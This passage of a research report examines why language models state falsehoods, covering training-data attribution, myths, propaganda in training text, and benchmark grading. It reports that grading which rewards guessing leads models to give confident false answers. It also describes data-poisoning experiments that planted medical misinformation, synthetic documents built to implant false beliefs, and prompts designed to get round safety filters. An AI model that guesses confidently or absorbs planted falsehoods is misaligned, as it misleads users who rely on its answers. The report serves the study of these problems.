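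Searching has since become much faster. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares an OLMo answer with all of the model's training data, including the data for post-training. It searches these 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) in about 4.5 seconds. Its index lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow. To find the longest passage that matches part of an answer, the tool looks up where that part would fall in the index and checks the entries on either side. It then keeps the passages with the rarest combinations of words and shows up to ten documents for each.

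A user can open these documents and judge them in context, which helps with cases like the local files. In one example, OLMo wrote a Tolkien-style story, and the tool matched the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. OLMo may have learned the phrase there or elsewhere. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as a cause of the answer or as evidence for it. The tool also finds only exact wording, so it misses myths the model has paraphrased.

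A false claim can come from text that never states it. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) traces errors of OLMo-7B to associations between words in its training data, Dolma. In one example, the context called for singers born in New York, but the model's output included some who were not. The method places the same phrase in many contexts and measures how often the same false output follows. If the output keeps recurring, the phrase is probably triggering it. A search of the training text for the false sentence would find nothing, and the error would count as a recall failure if the text gave the singer's real birthplace, or as an invention if it did not.

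### Removing the text and training again

To test directly whether particular documents caused a false statement, researchers would remove them, retrain the model and ask the question again. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) write in *DATE-LM* that this is prohibitively expensive for language models and that even approximate versions need hundreds of training runs. Researchers therefore usually estimate the documents' effect from a single trained model.

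The estimate uses gradients. A gradient gives the direction in which to adjust the model's numbers to make a piece of text more likely. Write *g*(*d*) for the gradient of a training document and *g*(*q*) for the gradient of the answer in question. The influence of the document is roughly

*g*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(*d*)

where *H* is a matrix that corrects for how sensitive the model is to changes in different directions. A large positive value means that learning from the document also pushed the model towards the answer.

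Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, applied a version of this method to a model with 8 billion parameters and its 160 billion tokens of training text. They compared it with BM25, a search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query. BM25 was better at finding passages that state a fact, but the influence method was better at finding passages that changed the model. The researchers measured that change by training the model for one more step on each passage and checking how much more likely the answer became. Many of the influential passages did not state the fact. Some reinforced a common name, or the kind of answer that usually follows a certain kind of question. The passages that stated the fact and those that influenced the model became more alike as models grew and saw more text,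 so the gap may be smaller for today's largest models. The study traced true answers, and false ones may behave differently.

Influence estimates can be wrong, and they seem to be least reliable for widely repeated claims. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, trained a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each one. A method called TRAK found about 90% of the sources when each fact appeared in one document, but less than 10% when each appeared in 50. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the question reduced TRAK's score to nearly zero. Both problems are likely with a popular myth, because many pages repeat it and many others resemble it.

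Part of the problem is the formula used to score the model during training. The usual score for a token to which the model gives probability *p* is −log *p*. When Yu and colleagues compute influence, they instead use −log[*p*/(1 − *p*)], whose gradient points the same way but is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − *p*). For a token that the model predicts with 99% confidence, it is a hundred times larger. Under the usual formula, the words that state a well-learned fact therefore add very little to the computed influence, and averaging over the whole document reduces their share further. Yu and colleagues also counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with 50 documents per fact, the two changes together raised the share of sources found from 1% to 100%. The new formula also improved results by a factor of up to 4.9 on a separate benchmark that does retrain the model.

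These methods are improving quickly, but Jiao and colleagues found that none was best at every task and that simpler techniques sometimes did as well. None of these studies samples a model's ordinary false answers and measures how many disappear when the matching text is removed from the training data, which is the measurement needed to estimate how much falsehood is copied. For OLMo, 38% of hallucinated package names have a possible source in the training text. The share that the text caused could be considerably lower, or higher if some of the other names were caused by text that doesn't contain them.

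### Popular myths

In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that many people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. They called a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if a model gives it because its training text makes it likely. The larger models of the time tended to do worse on these questions, as one would expect if they had learned the myths more thoroughly. This evidence is indirect because it comes from the models' answers and not from their training text.

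Krestnikov describes his experiments with consistent false rules as a controlled version of the same idea. The experimenter decides which falsehoods go into the text, so their source is known. In one series he used larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and paired each correct solution with a single false one. A model with no preference would give the correct solution 50%. When the choice of false solution followed no pattern the model could learn, the correct one got about 55%. When the model could learn the pattern, the correct one got about 43%.

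Models do not always prefer a consistent falsehood, though. Krestnikov also tried a rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a calculation and left the other steps correct. His 86-million-parameter models still preferred the correct solution (55.6%), and he has not tested an explanation for this. We therefore cannot yet say which myths a model will pick up.

Most people who repeat a myth believe it, so most imitative falsehoods are probably corpus errors. But a myth can start as a lie, as when a company invents a health claim and customers who believe it repeat it online. If the model learned the claim from the customers, the immediate source is a corpus error, even though the company lied.

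### Falsehoods planted on purpose

A mistaken author and a liar can write the same sentence, so the text alone can't show whether a falsehood was a mistake or a lie. Experimenters avoid this problem by planting the falsehoods themselves. In the best-known example, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of a training text with medical misinformation. Harmful answers to adversarial questions rose by 4.8%, according to a review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

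This comparison shows that the planted text caused the harm, but not that lies are worse than mistakes, because a model would presumably learn the same thing from the same words written in good faith. Liars differ in how they publish. A person who is wrong about a drug writes one page, while a propagandist can write thousands that all make the same claim, and can choose topics on which little else has been written.

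The best evidence on deliberate messaging outside the laboratory concerns the Chinese state. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared CulturaX, a public training text, with news articles they had traced to government scripts and articles from an official app. They found long overlaps in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64% of the total, which is about 41 times the number that come from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24%. When given the first half of distinctive phrases from these articles, commercial models completed them 3 to 10% of the time, so the phrases were probably in their training text.

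To test the effect, Waight and colleagues further trained the open model Llama 2 on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or random web pages. All three made the model's answers more favourable to the Chinese government, and scripted news had the largest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the new model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The original model answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy, while the model trained on scripted news answered no.

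The comparison with unscripted news on the same events is the most convincing part, because it rules out the explanation that any Chinese news would have had the same effect. But the experiment measures how favourable an answer is, and a favourable answer can be true, just as a government script can be free of lies. The study shows that coordinated messaging can influence a model's answers through its training text, but it doesn't count how many of those answers are false. Waight and colleagues say that none of their six studies is decisive on its own, and that the influence so far has probably been unintentional.

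Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* that state media supplied only 0.19% of the pages in a large English training text in 2025, down from 0.36% in 2013. The share can be much larger in languages with little text online, and it reached 17.8% for Uyghur. Government-controlled outlets supplied 39% of the English state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025 (33% and 82% with an older classification of the outlets). Li and colleagues attribute the latest jump mainly to independent public broadcasters, which began blocking web crawlers while the controlled outlets mostly did not. The balance of the text can therefore shift towards propaganda even if no more propaganda is written.

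### The dispute over Russian propaganda

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that it had tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. The chatbots repeated the false claims 33% of the time. The technology site The Decoder reported that they debunked the claims in another 48.2% of answers and were inconclusive in the remaining 18.2%. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) wrote in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and aimed them at chatbots more than at human readers.

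Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) replied in October with *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. "Grooming" means flooding the web with falsehoods so that chatbots will repeat them. A "data void" is a topic on which reliable sources have published little, so a search brings up whatever else there is. Alyukov and colleagues asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times each from each of two cities, and got 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%), nearly all from Microsoft's Copilot, cited Pravda sites, but only four (1%) used such a site to support the falsehood.

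Ten of the 13 questions were narrow ones about obscure claims, such as details about biological laboratories in Armenia, and three were broad ones about well-known falsehoods that major news outlets had already debunked. All 34 citations came in response to the narrow questions. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced Pravda citations for both kinds of question, so data voids are the better explanation. The pattern fits data voids, but it also fits grooming that targets data voids. Three broad questions are also a small sample, even if each is asked many times.

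NewsGuard's Sadeghi had already made a similar point in *AI and Data Voids* (June 2025), four months before the reply, arguing that propaganda exploits gaps in online information. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, likewise describes data voids as the targets of suspected grooming. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone may create a void artificially. The two explanations are compatible, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about how common the problem is and how much of it is deliberate.

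The 33% and the 5% measure different things. Alyukov and colleagues took only five of their 13 questions from NewsGuard. They say NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts, used some designed to get round safety filters, and counted claims that a chatbot had flagged as disinformation. Their own figure varies by product, and Gemini 2.5 Flash supported the false claim in 13.5% of its answers. Neither study sampled the questions people actually ask, so neither shows how often an ordinary user encounters this propaganda.

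Neither study shows whether the falsehoods came from training, either. The chatbots that Alyukov and colleagues tested could search the web, and NewsGuard wrote in its summary that the network was infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots. When a chatbot searches, the software adds the pages it finds to the text the model is working from, so a falsehood on one of those pages can reach the user even if the training text never contained it. Li and colleagues demonstrated this effect by giving a model articles from one country's state media, which shifted its answers on territorial disputes towards that country's claims. Asking the same questions with search turned on and off would distinguish falsehoods learned in training from those found through search.

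Web search also complicates the sum over stages. If the model answers correctly without search but then repeats a falsehood from a page it retrieved, the error appears in *D* − *N*, the term that concerns honesty, even though the model may only be passing on what it read. An evaluation of a chatbot with search should measure errors from retrieved pages separately.

For the training route, the most useful evidence would come from a developer who trained the same model with and without the propaganda. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes the kind of filter that such a test would need. The developers of this model for European languages removed Russian state propaganda from its training text by website and by topic, using lists such as the domains restricted by Latvia's media regulator. Filtering by website alone would probably miss a lot, because only 12% of the documents that Waight and colleagues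 matched to Chinese state media came from a known government or news site. The rest had spread to other parts of the web.

### Fiction, quotation and trust in sources

Some false sentences in the training text are neither corpus errors nor corpus lies. A novelist writes false sentences without believing them or expecting readers to. A newspaper may quote a politician's lie, and a fact-checker may repeat a myth to refute it. A search for a false claim will find these sentences too. The harm they do depends on whether the model learns the context along with the claim.

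One experiment suggests that models can learn a false claim even from a document labelled as false. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports a test of warning labels on artificial documents written to teach a model false facts. Every document opened with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make the model believe something false. When asked directly, the models identified the notice and classified the documents as false. Training on the documents still changed what the models treated as true, and the notice weakened the effect only for the most outlandish claims. Fact-checking articles may therefore teach models the claims they debunk, although such articles usually explain what is wrong with a claim, while these documents argued for it after the first line. Another variant suggested that models don't absorb a claim if they treat it as role-play during training. If so, novels may teach models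 fewer falsehoods than the results with notices would suggest.

Models can learn to rely more on some sources than on others. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, marked some training documents with random strings of characters. One string marked information that helped the model answer later questions, and another marked information that did not. In further training, the model made more use of new documents that carried the helpful string, although nobody had told it what the string meant. A website's name or style could work the same way. But a random string is a far cleaner signal than anything on the web, and a falsehood copied to a respectable site would have the same signal as the site's other content.

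A model can also recognise a poor source and still fail to discount it. According to *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), a benchmark called Learn2Discern separates two errors a model can make when it reads an answer attributed to a news outlet. The model may misjudge the outlet's reliability, or it may judge it correctly but fail to use that judgement. The models in the warning-label experiment seem to have made the second error during training. Even a correct rating of an outlet may not apply to all its claims. For example, a state broadcaster may report football scores accurately but lie about a war.

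## When does a model invent an answer to fill a gap in its knowledge?

In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Kalai and three co-authors use the example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

A gap-filling confabulation occurs only when a model lacks a fact and answers anyway. Which facts it lacks depends mostly on its training text, and whether it abstains depends mostly on post-training. Either more training text or more abstention could prevent such an error.

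### Why error-free text still leads to errors

The proof in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that error-free text still leads to errors rests on a comparison between generating true statements and recognising them. Imagine a sorting test in which half the statements are true ones, drawn as often as they occur in the kind of text the model learns from, and half are false ones picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Let *V* be the number of valid statements and *E* the number of plausible false ones. The model passes a statement as true if it gives it a probability above 1/*E*, and rejects it otherwise. Then

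error rate when generating ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − *V*/*E* − *δ*

Here *δ* measures poor calibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it passes and the share of real text those statements make up.

The factor of 2 follows from considering each of the two kinds of sorting mistake. If the model passes a false statement, that statement makes up 1/(2*E*) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/*E*, so it counts at least twice as much among the generated errors. If the model rejects true statements, it is giving them too little probability, at most 1/*E* each. A calibrated model gives all the statements it rejects, true and false, about as much total probability as they have in real text. The true ones can take up at most *V*/*E* of that total, and the rest goes to false statements.

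Suppose a model is asked about the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often. With 365 possible dates for each person, there are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones. The model has learned 800 of the birthdays and spreads its probability evenly over the year for the other 200 people. Each date for those people then falls just below the threshold, so the model rejects all 200 true statements, which make up 10% of the test. With *δ* at zero, the bound is 2 × 10% − 0.3% = 19.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%.

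Ordinary training keeps *δ* small. If the model gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling that probability down or up would make the training text more likely, which is the objective of training. A base model could avoid errors by answering "I don't know" to everything, but it would then model the text very poorly.

### Facts that appear exactly once

In the invented case, we knew that the model had missed 200 birthdays. Nobody knows that number for a real model, so *Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. The chance that the next item in a series will be new is roughly the share of items so far that have appeared exactly once. For example, if a birdwatcher has logged 100 birds, and 20 of them were the only one of their species, the chance that the next bird will be a new species is about one in five.

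The same goes for birthdays. Many pages give Einstein's, but someone else's may appear only in a single obituary. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, as in the earlier example, then about 20% of the birthdays that could come up next don't appear in it at all, and a calibrated base model will get nearly all of those wrong.

The once-seen birthdays therefore indicate the size of the gap but are not part of it. A model that had memorised every one of them would still have an error rate of about 20%, and the theorem's matching upper bound shows that some calibrated model does roughly this well. The errors the theorem predicts are gap-filling confabulations. If a real model also gets once-seen birthdays wrong, those errors are recall failures and add to the predicted rate.

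In the formal definition, the 20% is a share of training examples, not of people. Suppose a text states birthdays 1,000 times, eight times each for 100 celebrities and once each for 200 other people. Those 200 are two thirds of the people but only 20% of the mentions, so the estimate is 20%. It applies when questions cover people in proportion to how often the text mentions them. We should expect more errors on a benchmark that deliberately picks obscure people.

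The full bound for facts without a pattern, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*w* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

where *s* is the share of the *N* training examples whose fact appears only once, and *w* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows. For birthdays *w* is 364, so the second term costs half a percentage point. The third term matters more. With *s* at 20% and perfect calibration, a million examples guarantee an error rate of only 7.7%, while a hundred million guarantee 18%. For the 1,000 mentions above the formula guarantees nothing, and the 20% is only an estimate.

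The theorem assumes that the text is free of errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, that the answers are random and unrelated to one another, and that questions come from the same distribution as the text. Falsehoods in the text, or several ways to state each fact, would probably raise the error rate, so the bound is conservative on those points. Adding examples of "I don't know" to the text doesn't remove the problem, because the theorem already allows for them.

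Simulations seem to agree with the theory. According to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), Miao and Kearns varied how much of a training set was new and found that hallucination changed as an earlier version of the bound predicts.

*Innovation* (2026) gives a related bound that doesn't require calibration and is based on how often a model produces statements that were not in its training text. If only a few such statements are true and nothing in the text hints at which, most of the model's new statements will be false. For example, if one in a thousand unseen statements is true, there is a 95% probability that at least 98% of the model's new statements are false. These conditions fit birthdays but not arithmetic, where a model can work out a new sum from the rules.

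### What the bound leaves out

The bound is a minimum error rate, so a model can still get facts wrong when the bound is zero. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the paper published in *Nature*, compares capital cities with book and article references. Both tend to appear many times in the training text, so the share of once-seen facts should be low. Models rarely get capitals wrong, but they are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. If so, many invented references are recall failures, even though they look like clear examples of a model making things up.

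Other errors come from the way a model represents its input. When researchers asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. It receives the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as individual letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out first and correctly counted one D. The once-seen bound also does not cover falsehoods copied from the training text, or questions unlike anything in it.

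The argument's most important limit is that it applies only to calibrated models, which in practice means base models. A program that had only a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated as a model of text. Post-training can move a model in this direction. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. OpenAI's summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* rejects the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable. Some questions will always be unanswerable, but a model can decline to answer them.

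### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and his co-authors argue that assistants still guess because of the way developers test them. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, while abstaining always scores 0, so even a birthday guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed give no credit for abstaining, and the tenth, WildBench, may still rate it below a fair answer that contains factual errors.

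Kalai and colleagues show the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Score if each wrong answer costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

By accuracy, o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini, although it gave nearly four times as many false answers. The researchers then told both models that only correct answers count and that they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%, but its false answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. The instruction did not change what the model knew, so the rate of false answers depends on how readily a model guesses as well as on how much it doesn't know.

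The proposed remedy is to charge for wrong answers and to say so in the question. The evaluator picks a confidence threshold *t*, gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining, and deducts *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong one. An answer with a probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. Take a model that is 60% sure of its answer:

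| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score if it answers | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

(The 2025 version mistakenly prints the penalty at 0.75 as 2.) Several national exams use penalties like these or once did. The new part is stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust to it.

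Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 to see which methods each kind of grading would favour. The model answers twice, checks whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. With no grading rule stated, the safeguard cut errors in all four models but also cut accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro, for example, so a developer who cares about accuracy tables would drop it. With the rule stated in the question, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers. At a penalty of zero, where abstaining is pointless, the model instead picked the better of its two answers. Even with the rule stated, all four models were overconfident. Without the safeguard, their scores at penalties of 3 and 9 were negative, so they would have done better to abstain every time.

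This is good evidence that accuracy scores discourage caution. It is weaker evidence that they cause the guessing, since the experiment did not compare the same model trained under different grading rules. Stated penalties also have a practical drawback. As Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, ordinary users seldom say how sure they want a model to be.

### Asking the same question again

A high error rate on obscure birthdays suggests that a model is filling gaps in its knowledge, but it doesn't show which answers the model invented. If the training text is public, researchers can search it, as Ravichander and colleagues did to separate their Type C errors from Type A. Most models' training text isn't public, so outsiders can only ask those models more questions.

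Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, turn this into a re-elicitation test. They take a question that a model got wrong and ask it again in other wordings that add no hints, with different instructions, and with different settings for how randomly the software picks each token. The results give each wrong answer one of three labels:

- *Semantic illusion*: at least one of the repeats gets a correct answer.
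- *Expressed uncertainty*: no answer is correct, but the model says at least once that it is unsure or doesn't know.
- *Confabulation*: every answer is wrong, and the model never expresses doubt.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know that Noah built it.

Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on questions from SimpleQA and another trivia set, without web search. They wrote 30 paraphrases of each question to find out how many the test needs. The labels from about ten paraphrases largely matched those from all 30, with a kappa of 0.8 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). They recommend ten as the default.

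The researchers ran the test under two sets of instructions. One asked only for answers, and the other also let the model say "I don't know". They also ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on the original questions. The table gives the share of wrong answers with each label and the average results for the seven methods that rely on signs of uncertainty.

| | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
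|---|---|---|---|
| **Answers only** | | | |
| Share of wrong answers | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| Missed by detectors | 35.6% | 34.2% | 22.9% |
| Corrected, once detected | 29.5% | 3.9% | 0% |
| **"I don't know" allowed** | | | |
| Share of wrong answers | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| Missed by detectors | 35.9% | 50.4% | 30.8% |
| Corrected, once detected | 30.4% | 2.2% | 0.4% |

The clearest difference is in correction, where these methods fixed about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected but almost none of the confabulations. Methods that bring in outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations. The detection figures are much less certain because the seven methods differed widely. For example, the 50.4% detection rate has a standard deviation of 33.5 points across methods.

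One objection is that the result is circular, since a confabulation is defined as an error that rewording doesn't fix. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods saw only the original question, and that the gap also appears for methods that don't use paraphrases. This answers only part of the objection, because a question that a model gets wrong in every wording is also a harder question, and most methods would do worse on it whatever the reason for the error.

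### How much of this is missing knowledge?

Kim and colleagues treat the confabulation rate as an upper bound on the knowledge that a model can't reach. Testing more paraphrases can lower the rate but not raise it, because a single correct answer turns a confabulation into a semantic illusion. Knowledge that the model can't reach includes both facts it never learned and facts it has stored but doesn't produce under any wording the researchers tried. The label can also include copied falsehoods, because a model that has learned a myth from its training text may repeat it under every wording.

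However, the bound only works if the model can't admit ignorance. Allowing "I don't know" cut the confabulation rate from 36% to 4%, although the models still lacked the same facts. To bound missing knowledge, we should also count the questions on which a model expressed doubt but never gave the right answer. The total is then similar under both sets of instructions, at 38% of wrong answers for the first and 36% for the second.

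Lucky guesses can make the test label a real gap in knowledge as a semantic illusion. A model that picks at random from ten plausible answers each time has a 65% chance of hitting the right one at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and one correct answer is enough for that label. This may happen fairly often, since the median question among the semantic illusions got a correct answer in only 17% of its paraphrases from Gemma and 13% from Llama. A stricter rule, such as requiring several correct answers, would exclude more lucky guesses but also some real knowledge.

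The drop from 36% to 4% also needs careful interpretation, because a single "I don't know" among many confident wrong answers changes the label. The figures don't show that the models reliably admitted ignorance, but they do show that permission to decline made the model express doubt at least once on most of these questions, which fits the argument about grading.

Both models are small. Calderon and colleagues found that the frontier models they tested had encoded nearly all the Wikipedia facts in the study, so missing knowledge probably explains a smaller share of those models' errors on such facts.

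### Two incompatible meanings of "confabulation"

In psychiatry, a patient who confabulates fills a gap in memory with a false account, without meaning to deceive. AI researchers have based at least two tests on this idea, and they differ in which answers count as confabulation.

The better-known test comes from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal, *Nature*, 2024), which defines a confabulation as a wrong answer that is also arbitrary, so that asking again can produce a different one. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* also describes such answers as arbitrary or mutually inconsistent, and takes the inconsistency as a sign that the model holds no stable belief. To measure the inconsistency, researchers sample several answers, group them by meaning, and calculate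 the entropy of the groups, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group. For ten answers, the entropy ranges from 0 if they all mean the same thing to about 2.3 if they all mean different things.

For Kim and colleagues, what matters is that the answer stays wrong, whether or not it varies. (Yarin Gal is an author of both papers.)

| Answers to repeated questions | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
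|---|---|---|
| Vary, and are never right | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| Vary, and are sometimes right | Confabulation, when wrong | Semantic illusion |
| Always the same wrong answer | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |

This assumes that the model never expresses doubt. The two papers agree about DeepSeek's three wrong birthdays, provided that further tries would also have been wrong. They disagree about a model that always gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, so a "confabulation rate" from one paper can't be compared with a rate from the other.

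This report defines gap-filling confabulation by its cause, which neither test measures directly. Variation is probably the better sign of invention, since a model without relevant information is unlikely to give the same date each time. But a model may fill a gap with the same stereotyped guess each time, such as the most common first name in a country. Its answers may also vary because it recalls a stored fact only some of the time.

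### Stubborn errors

Wrong answers that stay the same across samples are a problem for any detector that looks for disagreement. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed, 2026) calls these errors stubborn hallucinations, and calls those that change from sample to sample transient. It attributes transient errors to missing knowledge and stubborn ones to a mistake or rule of thumb that the model has memorised. A detector based on semantic entropy gives a stubborn error the same low score as a well-known fact.

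Liew and colleagues try to distinguish learned facts from memorised errors by how well the answer survives small changes to the model's parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until small changes no longer improve the model's score, which can be pictured as reaching the bottom of a valley. If the model learned a fact from many different contexts, many parameters support the answer, and the valley should be wide. If it memorised an error from a few noisy examples, the valley should be narrow, so that even a slight shift in the parameters makes the answer much less likely.

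Measuring the shape of the valley directly is expensive in a large model. Their method instead adds a little random noise to the numbers that represent the question, and compares the gradient (the direction in which training would adjust the model) before and after. The score is

‖*g*‖ × (1 − cos *θ*)

where ‖*g*‖ is the size of the gradient without noise and *θ* is the angle between the two gradients. When the researchers did measure the valleys, they were on average 2.5 times sharper for stubborn errors than for facts, and the cheaper score followed the sharpness closely, with a correlation of 0.855.

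It is less clear whether this works for popular myths. The explanation depends on errors having thin support in the training text. A myth that appears on thousands of pages in many contexts has broad support, so its valley is probably wide, like a fact's. The method also needs access to the model's internal numbers, which most companies don't give to outsiders.

Post-training may also reward an invented answer in the way that Atmakuru and Goyal described. The model could then give the same answer every time, and repeated sampling would no longer reveal that the answer began as a guess.

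### What decides whether a model answers

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, summarises the leading account of what happens inside a model when it answers or declines. In this account, the model declines by default. When it processes a name it has learned to recognise, certain internal features (patterns of activity that stand for something specific) become active and suppress the refusal. Ferrando and colleagues proposed this account in 2025 from work on Google's Gemma 2, and Lindsey and colleagues found the same pattern in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

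The mechanism fails when a name is familiar but the fact is missing. A model's training data may include a dozen papers by a computer scientist but not their birthday. The familiar name then suppresses the refusal, and the model has to answer without the date. On this account, invention should be most common for people and places the model has learned only some facts about, and less common for those it has learned nothing about.

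Kazei found the opposite default in Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. The test had 784 questions about well-known facts, obscure facts, and events after the model's training data ended. The model got 30% right, declined 19% and got 51% wrong. All 147 refusals were on questions about recent events, and nearly all of those questions name a year. The model never declined any of the 153 questions about obscure facts, although it got about two thirds of them wrong. For example, when asked who won the Oscar for best actor at the 1968 ceremony, it confidently named the wrong man. The refusals seem to depend on the date in the question and not on whether the model has learned the answer.

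Kazei then searched 32,768 internal features of this model. Several marked an upcoming refusal, but none marked a confabulation. One of the refusal features could trigger the first word of a typical refusal ("As of my knowledge cutoff…"). When this model lacks a fact, it seems to invent an answer in the same way that it ordinarily answers.

Changing the model's internal activity gave similar results. Kazei took 30 questions that Qwen had answered wrongly and pushed its activity towards refusal. Almost all the replies then opened like a refusal, but only 30% ended as one, and the rest gave an answer. Forcing the opening words of a refusal had about the same effect. Pushing the other way on 30 questions that Qwen had declined turned 77% of the refusals into wrong answers, while 93% of a set of correct answers stayed correct. The push changed whether Qwen tried to answer but had little effect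 on its knowledge.

Models also differ in how often they decline to answer. Meta's Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it failed to answer correctly, while Qwen declined only about a third. Kazei attributes the difference to post-training. Meta's included a stage that taught the model to decline questions it would otherwise get confidently wrong, and the published reports for Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. This explanation is plausible, but the models differ in many other ways. Kazei also worked alone, tested only models of up to 4 billion parameters, and used an unverified answer key for 400 of the questions. The results show that not all models decline by default, but they don't contradict the findings on Gemma 2 and Claude.

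Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before a model wrote its first word, they compared its scores for the most likely word to begin an answer and the most likely word to begin an abstention. The higher score correctly predicted whether the model would answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases. On unanswerable questions, the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the time, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

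The models did partly distinguish unanswerable questions from answerable ones. When one question of each kind was picked at random, the difference between the two scores ranked them correctly about 81% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to answer or abstain to a small set of components, typically about 5% of each model. Those that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. Moderately strengthening the abstaining components reduced unwarranted answers from 30% to 20% but raised unwarranted abstentions from 32% to 42%.

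A separate small program that read the activity of these components chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81% of the time, against 69% for the models themselves, and cut unwarranted abstentions from 32% to 13%. The models therefore contain more information about whether they should answer than their behaviour reflects. However, the components' names don't fully describe their roles. Removing the ones that favour answering made models more likely to answer, apparently because those components also carry much of the information that distinguishes answerable from unanswerable questions.

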